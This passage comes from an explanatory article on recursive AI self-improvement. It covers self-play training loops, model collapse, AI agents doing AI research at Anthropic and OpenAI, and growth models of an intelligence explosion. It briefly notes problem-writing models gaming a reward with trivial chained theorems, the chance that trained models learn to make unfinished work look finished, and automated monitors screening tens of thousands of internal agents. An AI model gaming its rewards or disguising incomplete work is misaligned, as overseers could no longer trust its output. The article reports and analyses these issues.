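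Bailey and colleagues used a much stronger verifier, the proof checker of the programming language Lean, and set their system 3,323 formal mathematics problems to solve. For each unsolved problem, one model writes an easier related problem as a stepping stone. A second model tries to prove both, and a third, called the Guide, grades whether the stepping stone is relevant and cleanly stated. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The smaller model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes, which makes the result less surprising.

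### Models that write their own updates

In the loops described so far, people decide how to turn the surviving answers into a weight update. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT let the model make some of these decisions. Their system, SEAL, shows a model a new text, and the model writes notes to train on. In some tasks it also chooses training settings such as the learning rate. A program carries out the update, tests the updated model, and rewards the kinds of notes that raised its score.

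After two rounds of this, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 47.0 per cent of questions about a passage that was no longer in its prompt, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. Training on notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3 per cent. But when the model learned one passage after another, it began to forget the earlier ones, so SEAL doesn't yet allow a model to keep learning indefinitely.

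The systems below use different models and tests, so their gains aren't comparable. How long each loop kept working is more informative.

| System | Verifier | Rounds | Gain | When gains levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | The model's own grades | 2 after initial training | 10.5 points in win rate | Not within the run |
| R-Zero | The model's most common answer | 10 | 2.9 points in mathematics at best | Round 3, then a steep fall |
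| Absolute Zero | Python | Counted in training steps | 5.7 points (3B), 10.2 (7B), 13.2 (14B) | About 200 steps for 3B, later for the others |
| Guided self-play in Lean | Proof checker | 200 | Estimated ceiling 7% above ordinary reinforcement learning | Still rising slowly towards an estimated 67% of problems |
| SEAL | Test score after the update | 2 | 13.5 points over training on the passage | Unclear |

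*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-improvement has been strongest where the verifier was strongest. It ranks proof checkers as the strongest verifiers, followed by software tests, learned judges and, last, a model's own confidence.

### How the loops break down

The R-Zero paper reported gains over three rounds. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes R-Zero's lead author, ran the method for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions*. The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from an initial 46.2 to 49.1 in round three, then fell to 34.6.

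The share of valid questions in a sample fell from 76.5 per cent in round one to 39.5 per cent by round five. The invalid questions had missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous terms. The reward is probably part of the reason, since it favours questions that split the Solver's answers, and both ambiguous and hard questions do that. R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions with moderate agreement among the Solver's answers, lowered the valid share further, to 27.6 per cent in round five.

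To test whether this mattered, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. In the first, 507 of the questions were invalid, and in the second, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them. The model scored 46.5 after training on the flawed set, hardly better than with no training, and 49.9 after training on the repaired one.

The Solver's answers also got worse. By round ten, its most common answer was right for only 2 per cent of the valid questions, so the loop was training it almost entirely on errors. The shared mistake in the worked example is a smaller case of the same problem.

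The questions also became less varied. The five most common types grew from 17 per cent of the training sample in round one to 69 per cent in round five. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but the Challenger could escape the penalty by rephrasing the same exercise.

A perfect verifier doesn't prevent this kind of drift. After Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, more than 80 per cent of the problem-writing model's output came to consist of long statements that chained many alternatives together with "or". These problems were provable, and the model was rewarded for them, but they taught the solver little. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem was worth proving. Even the Guide depended on human judgement, because the researchers had read generated problems and written its instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

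The solver can fail too. With a common reinforcement learning method, its answers became so uniform that it either always solved a problem or never did. The problem-writing model earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Chen and colleagues describe another experiment in which a model was trained on code with an accurate pass-or-fail reward. Its performance first improved and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier version didn't prevent the collapse.

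Li and colleagues stopped R-Zero's collapse with their version, R-Quest. It first trains the Solver to label faulty questions as invalid. It then compares each new question with eight others from the same batch and gives the question no reward if any of the eight is essentially the same exercise. If 10 per cent of the batch is of the same type as a given question, that question has about a 43 per cent chance of passing (0.9⁸). At 30 per cent, the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

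R-Quest scored 51.9 in round ten, and at least 94 per cent of its questions were valid from round four onwards. The repair prevented a collapse, but performance levelled off, with the second five rounds adding only 0.3 points to the 51.6 reached within the first five. R-Quest also doesn't learn entirely from its own data, since GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the labels for the Solver's initial training in spotting bad questions.

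### Model collapse

A loop can also decay with no reward to exploit, because generated data replace real data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to this problem, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

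Much of this comes from sampling. Suppose a phrase appears in one sentence in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. If it does, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in that sample will never write the phrase. Each generation loses more rare material this way, and later generations don't recover it.

How serious this is depends on whether developers keep the old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers don't normally throw real data away, so experiments that replace it are unrealistic. In a simple regression model, they found that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each one trains only on the previous one's output. When the data accumulate, those added in generation n make up only 1/n of the pool, and their noise adds 1/n² of the first generation's error. The sum 1 + 1/4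 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error never exceeds the first generation's by more than 65 per cent.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also notes that replacing data and accumulating it can have very different effects, but that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

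Part of this disagreement is about the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a model doing much worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. The regression example is a collapse only under the second definition. Ten generations of accumulated data leave the error about 55 per cent higher than at the start, whereas ten times as much real data would have cut it to about a tenth.

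The milder conclusion seems more accurate for a laboratory that trains on its own models' output, because the laboratory can keep its real data and filter what it adds. *SynthSentry* (2026), which looks at synthetic text in training collections, notes that the known remedies assume a developer who controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels. A laboratory that makes its own training data meets that condition, but one that collects text from the web may not. Unfiltered output is a poor substitute for new real data, though, so a shortage of human text would still matter.

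### Bringing in new information

A model that checks its own answers can only refine what it has already learned. When Python runs a program or Lean checks a proof, the result can show that the model was wrong, so the loop gains information that wasn't in the weights. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play stalls when it generates more data without adding anything the model can learn from. They recommend using larger models as the material grows richer and drawing tasks from outside sources. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes two systems that already use outside sources. SPICE takes questions and reference answers from documents, and R-Few uses labelled examples. Both depend more on human data in exchange for a more reliable check.

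*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and Dolev, 2026) removes human data even from pretraining. Two models start from random weights. One writes small programs, a simple computer runs them, and the other model learns to predict the output byte by byte. Neither model trains on natural data, but the model that predicts gets steadily better at predicting natural data as the compute for self-play increases. Cowsik and Dolev call this an initial proof of concept. The improvement shows that some of what the model learns from arbitrary programs carries over to natural data, but not that the method could match training on human text at an affordable cost.

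## AI agents that carry out AI research

In the loops described so far, people choose what to improve and how to score it before the loop begins. A research project at an AI laboratory includes those choices, along with weeks of programming and many failed experiments. Agents now do much of this work, though most figures on how much come from the AI companies themselves, which often use their own models to measure it.

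Epoch AI has listed the tasks that make up AI research and suggested that laboratories could use such a list to sort their logs of AI use, for example by separating "writing experiment code" from deciding which experiment to run next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the use of the company's own coding agents in this way, into six phases from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings.

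A project of this kind might start with a team that wants its next model to keep working through long programming tasks, because the current one stops halfway. The example is invented, but the figures for each step below come from real laboratories.

### Choosing the question

People decide whether giving up early matters more than the model's other faults and deserves staff time and chips. OpenAI writes that its staff set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of the text its coding agents produce. That fraction may understate the agents' influence, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. But when a researcher asks an agent for ten ideas and picks one, the researcher still decides which idea to pursue.

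### Writing the code

The team now needs a set of long practice tasks, a program that scores them and some changes to the training code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's engineers set the goal for work like this but no longer have to supply the method.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company counts only lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude, which leaves out scripts and experimental code that nobody merges. Anthropic's leaders include such code when they put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more. Other automatic tools produced some of the lines that the company doesn't credit to Claude, so people typed only part of the remainder.

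The share of code written by AI doesn't measure its share of the work. An engineer may spend a morning deciding what a program should do and an hour checking it without writing a line. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Claude also reviews code at Anthropic, reading every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. People still review code, but they now struggle to keep up with the volume.

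### Running the experiments

Next, the team trains small models with and without the new practice tasks and compares them. Agents can start these training runs, monitor them and fix failures. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

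OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern is a step towards the automated AI researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028. OpenAI set the intern target itself and used its own measurements to decide that it had met it.

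By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

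OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of researchers' requests. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The analysis excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably more common in open-ended research than in routine engineering.

Agents have made the most progress in providing technical help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Among researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown substantially, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

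### Interpreting the results

Suppose the models that practised long tasks score three points higher. The practice may have worked, the difference may be luck, or the models may have learned to make unfinished work look finished. Anthropic says people are still better than Claude at knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

Anthropic has tried to measure how quickly Claude is catching up with human researchers. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 where a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. Several Claude models saw the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview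 won 64 per cent in April 2026.

The researcher had chosen badly at every one of these moments, which favours the models. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a project contained equal numbers of both kinds, a model with win rates of 64 and 20 per cent would beat the researcher 42 per cent of the time. A team can't tell during a project which kind of moment it is facing, so it couldn't give the model only the decisions the researcher would get wrong. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still evidence of progress, since both models faced the same moments.

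### Deciding what enters the next model

A change that helps small models may do nothing for a large one, or may damage an ability that the team didn't test. So someone has to decide whether to include new practice tasks in the main training run. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Agents contribute to the training of other models. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite OpenAI's claim from July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model (post-training is the work done after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) and that this saved researchers several weeks. They add that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution, so outsiders have little evidence for judging how much of the work the agent did.

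METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in the article that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence to which METR gave the most weight in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

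### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure all of these steps with a single index, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, using Epoch AI's scale of automation levels from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

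According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would have to identify a problem, work out a solution, build and test it, and deploy it, all without a person. In the invented project, an agent that built the practice tasks from a short request would be at AL4. To reach AL5, it would have to notice on its own that the model gives up early and then put the fix into the next model.

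Anthropic found that Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude was collaborating under close direction (AL3) in roughly two thirds of it. None had reached AL5.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much they involved AI, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels of AI involvement.

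If Claude tends to overrate AI's contribution, that could therefore affect the result twice. Written records may also miss decisions that people make in conversation, which would make the share of AI work look larger than it is. The index shows who does the work but doesn't measure how fast it goes. If a task moved from AL3 to AL4 but the team still had to wait three weeks for the same experiments to finish, the index would rise even though the project took as long as before.

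Much of the safety monitoring is automatic too. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. One monitor checks their actions before they take effect. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person, Mint reports. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, so the researchers on a project have to notice if an agent runs a safe but pointless experiment.

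### Two research questions without a supervisor

The laboratories' figures mostly describe agents that work alongside researchers. In the experiment that Salvaggio cites, Kirgis and colleagues tested how far agents get without human guidance. They used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them on the web.

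The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables have shifted away from its training data. In the test, the second question is called TabPFN, after a model of this kind.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls, credit for chips to run experiments, and access to the open web. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

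| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The literature reviews impressed both graders, who also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own.

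The agents then stopped testing those hypotheses too soon. The one working on personas planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results, and stopped after five hours. The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal had an advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failures don't show that every other signal would fail. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

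The agents could have a copy of the model review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds of review it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews contained many of the objections that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to go back and try something else.

Kirgis and colleagues think the AI reviewer could serve as the missing verifier, which developers could use to train better research agents. But they warn that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

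The agents showed no sign of hiding or misrepresenting results. They dropped exciting claims when the evidence contradicted them. One checked a result that seemed to reverse its main finding and discovered a statistical error. Their problem was deciding what to do after an experiment failed.

Two papers are a very small sample. There were five runs, including two pilots and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold. The repeat failed in much the same ways. The graders had co-written the test, had answered the same questions themselves, and knew that an agent had written the papers. This may have made them harsher, but some faults were obvious. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. The standard was also high, since the conference rejects most submissions.

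Papers by AI have done better in blind review. In 2025 the developers of one system, AI Scientist-v2, submitted three papers to a workshop at another leading conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But such results are weak evidence of reliability, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

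### Tasks with clear scores

Agents do much better when people give them a score to raise. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

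Anthropic warns against reading the factor of 52 as a gain in real training, because the factor depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Comparing models is more useful, since they all start from the same code. Other developers have reported similar successes. For example, Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model.

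Anthropic has also tried agents on a problem from AI safety. The question is whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. A method's score is the share of this gap that it closes:

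(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 per cent accuracy and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would close 50 per cent of the gap. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the real gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which shared their findings with one another, closed 97 per cent.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or about $22 an hour. Two people working full-time for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. The comparison is therefore less even than it looks from the percentages, but an organisation can add agent hours much more easily than it can hire researchers.

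Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project because the agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment, though it notes that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Kirgis and colleagues instead class it as a task that a program can check, because the score came from how well the stronger model performed. An agent can use such a score to see whether a method has worked, whereas the agents in the two NeurIPS projects had to judge whether they had an answer worth having.

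How much this distinction matters depends on what drives progress in AI. Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude is already good at. If that is right, agents could greatly speed up AI development even if they never choose good research questions. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier work consists of raising a well-defined score and how much is open-ended.

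The safety experiment gives a reason for caution about Anthropic's argument. The agents' method closed nearly all of the gap on the models in the experiment, but it didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Someone then has to decide whether to adjust the method, change the score or drop the approach, and the agents in the NeurIPS test handled decisions of that kind badly.

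## The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Agents that write code and run experiments can speed up a laboratory without causing its progress to keep accelerating. I. J. Good's argument holds only if the ability to find improvements also grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Cunningham and colleagues express this comparison as a quantitative condition, starting from an equation that economists already used to study growth in general.

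### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. For AI research it looks like this:

improvement per year = k × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponents λ and φ are elasticities. If labour rises by 1 per cent and efficiency stays fixed, yearly improvement changes by about λ per cent. If efficiency rises by 1 per cent and labour stays fixed, it changes by about φ per cent. The value of φ combines two opposing effects of earlier discoveries, which give researchers better methods to build on but leave fewer easy discoveries to make.

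"Improvement" means the amount added to A. Raising A from 1 to 2 takes one unit of improvement, and raising it from 2 to 4 takes two. Yearly improvement therefore has to double every time efficiency doubles, or each doubling will take longer than the last. With φ = 0.4, yearly improvement rises by a factor of only 2^0.4, or about 1.32. If the first doubling takes 12 months, a staff of the same size will need 18 months for the next and 28 for the one after. Past discoveries still speed up research in this example, since φ is above zero, but not enough to keep the doubling time from growing.

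In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the one before. Growth slows if φ is below one, stays exponential if φ equals one, and accelerates if φ is above one.

A laboratory can make up for a low φ by hiring more researchers. If research labour grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at that rate multiplied by λ / (1 − φ), a ratio known as the return to research. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.4, the return is 1.67, so if the staff grows by 10 per cent a year, efficiency grows by about 17 per cent a year. The semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going by adding researchers in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Bloom and others that puts φ well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms also find values below one.

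### AI as an input to research

In Jones's equation, people do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute and helps produce further improvements. In their version, better algorithms affect future research directly, through φ, and indirectly, by making models more capable.

Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by 1 per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in capability raises yearly improvement by 0.5 per cent. The route through the models then contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a loop because each step passes on only its own share of the change, and separate loops add up. With staff and computing power fixed, progress accelerates if

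φ + (response of improvement to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

With φ = 0.4, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, and progress fades. If capability helped research somewhat more, the total could be 0.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.1, and progress would accelerate. The same rule for doubling times applies, with the total in place of φ. If the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases, the second takes 12.9 months in the fading case and 11.2 in the accelerating one, a difference an outsider would struggle to detect. The eleventh doubling takes 24 months in the fading case and 6 in the accelerating one. If the total stayed at 1.1, efficiency would become infinite after about 15 years, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

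The value probably wouldn't stay at 1.1, because elasticities change, for example as agents use up the kinds of improvement they are good at finding. The condition applies directly to efficiency, and capability accelerates too only if it keeps responding as strongly to efficiency gains. The capability that matters for the loop is skill at AI research, which may improve without broader abilities.

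### A form that researchers can measure

It is hard to measure how strongly capability affects improvement without knowing how people, agents and chips work together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine researchers, AI agents and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. Subtracting φ from both sides of the condition and dividing by 1 − φ then gives a product of three factors:

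return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

With this change, the fading example becomes 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 and still fades, while the accelerating one becomes 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17 and still accelerates.

On a steady growth path, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A 2024 estimate has pretraining efficiency tripling each year, while later estimates for the whole development process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Growth in research effort is an average of the growth in staff, experimental compute and inference compute, weighted by the laboratory's spending on each. A company that spends its money well will buy more of an input until another dollar would help research just as much if spent on a different input, so its spending shares reflect how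 much research depends on each one. Staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but the laboratories haven't published their spending shares.

The hardest factor to measure is how much research effort increases as models become more capable. Researchers could test directly how much a better model speeds up whole research projects, or they could estimate the effect from spending. A laboratory can get more work from AI by running more copies of a model or by using a better model, and studies from 2023 imply that one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running models gives the point's effect on total research effort, but nobody outside the laboratories knows that share.

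Cunningham and colleagues estimate how capability responds to efficiency using Epoch AI's comparison of index scores with training compute across many models. They assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. They estimate that scores rise by about 4.5 index points each time compute doubles, or 6.5 points each time it rises by a factor of e (about 2.72). The gain per doubling has stayed close to constant over many orders of magnitude of compute, so they consider this the best measured of the factors.

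### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate the return to research to one because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Acceleration is then self-sustaining only if each index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

The threshold can be understood from one year's progress, which triples efficiency and adds about 7 points to the index. With a return of one, research effort must also triple for efficiency to keep growing at the same rate. For better models alone to supply the extra effort, each of those 7 points must increase research effort by roughly 15 per cent. Anthropic would have met the condition if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

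They estimate the actual figure from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, assuming that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when the older model came out. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported getting about four times as much done with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded.

The small difference between the two rates compounds quickly. Over 15 points, growth of 15 per cent per point multiplies research productivity by 8.1, while 9 per cent multiplies it by 3.6. The exact threshold of 1/6.5 is a continuous growth rate, which gives a tenfold increase over the same 15 points. The 8.1 is lower because it uses a rounded rate compounded once per point.

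With the 9 per cent figure, the three factors multiply to about 0.56, so algorithmic progress is not self-sustaining and outside inputs still have to drive it. Even so, AI could more than double the pace of progress. If growth in staff and experimental compute raises efficiency at a steady rate without AI, then in this model a loop of strength 0.56 eventually multiplies that rate by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, with training compute fixed.

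The threshold of 15 per cent depends on several assumptions:

- Efficiency grows at a steady rate. The ratio of the two growth rates stops being a good measure of the return to research if AI pushes progress off its usual path.
- Research effort triples each year. This leaves out inference compute, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.
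- Work by AI runs into diminishing returns in the same way as work by people, so the history of human research is a guide to what AI research will achieve.
- Better algorithms raise capability just as extra compute would. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that recent algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, which makes the two hard to treat as equivalent.

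The estimate of 9 per cent is weaker still, because the fourfold gain behind it is the engineers' own impression, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. In a summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive, based on the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. A twofold gain would give 4.4 per cent per point.

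Uplift also measures how much more people get done, whereas research effort includes experiments that take just as long with a better model. An earlier estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold rise in its output multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is about 3 per cent per point over 16 points. In the estimate from spending, running models would have to take up half of all research spending for the laboratory to reach the threshold, even if one index point is worth 35 per cent more copies of a model. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low.

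These corrections all lower the estimate, but the estimate is an average, so the current value could be higher. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last four would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Whether it keeps rising depends partly on how well extra AI labour can substitute for scarce experimental compute, which Whitfill and Wu examine in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

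In a note on their paper, Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The comparison of 15 with 9 is best read as an example of how to do the calculation once better data exist. It is some evidence that the loop was below the threshold on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but we can infer little from it about the next model.

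### Estimates of the return to software research

The return to research has been measured for longer than the other factors. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI did all the research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They define the return, r, as the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. On a steady growth path, r equals the return in the calibration.

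In their toy model, a computer runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computer can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and just over one month. Each doubling continues to take a quarter less time than the one before, so the model's efficiency becomes infinite 8 months after the start.

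The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last. This is a special case of the three-factor condition. Here, AI does all the research, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so the other two factors multiply to one and the condition depends only on the return.

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, which has a median of 1.4 and gives a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies between 0.8 and 2.4. At 1.4, each doubling would take 82 per cent as long as the one before, while at 0.8 it would take 19 per cent longer. Central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson also mention a preliminary Epoch AI analysis, which suggests that the return for language models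 is at least as high as for computer vision.

A return above one is consistent with the finding that φ is below one for software. If λ is one, a return of 1.4 means that φ is about 0.29. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress would fade. If AI does all the research and its output grows in proportion to efficiency, the loop adds 1 to the 0.29, and the total of about 1.29 is well above the threshold of one.

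The choice of return matters a great deal for the calibration. Using different values for it, with the response of capability to efficiency still at 6.5, gives these thresholds:

| Return to research | Origin of the value | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Low end for computer vision | 19% |
| 1.0 | Calibration by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.4 | Median for computer vision | 11% |
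| 2.1 | Efficiency growing tenfold a year, effort threefold | 7% |
| 2.4 | High end for computer vision | 6% |

Any return above about 1.8 would put the threshold below the 9 per cent estimate and reverse the calibration's result. A return of 1.8 is well within the range for computer vision.

The computer vision estimates may be too high, however. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. If the computing power for their experiments grew faster than their numbers, total effort grew faster than the estimate allows for, and the true return is lower. The data also describe how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the toy model needs gains in how efficiently they can run one. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) find that the estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models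 put a lot of probability on returns above one, but also some on returns below it. They consider the data on both research effort and its results very imperfect.

More copies of an AI researcher may also add less than the toy model implies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements early on, but spending more than a few thousand dollars per run yielded almost no further gains, whereas further spending on human labour kept producing them. If this result is typical, cheaper copies would add little on their own, and the loop would need models that are better at research.

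### How revenue adds a second loop

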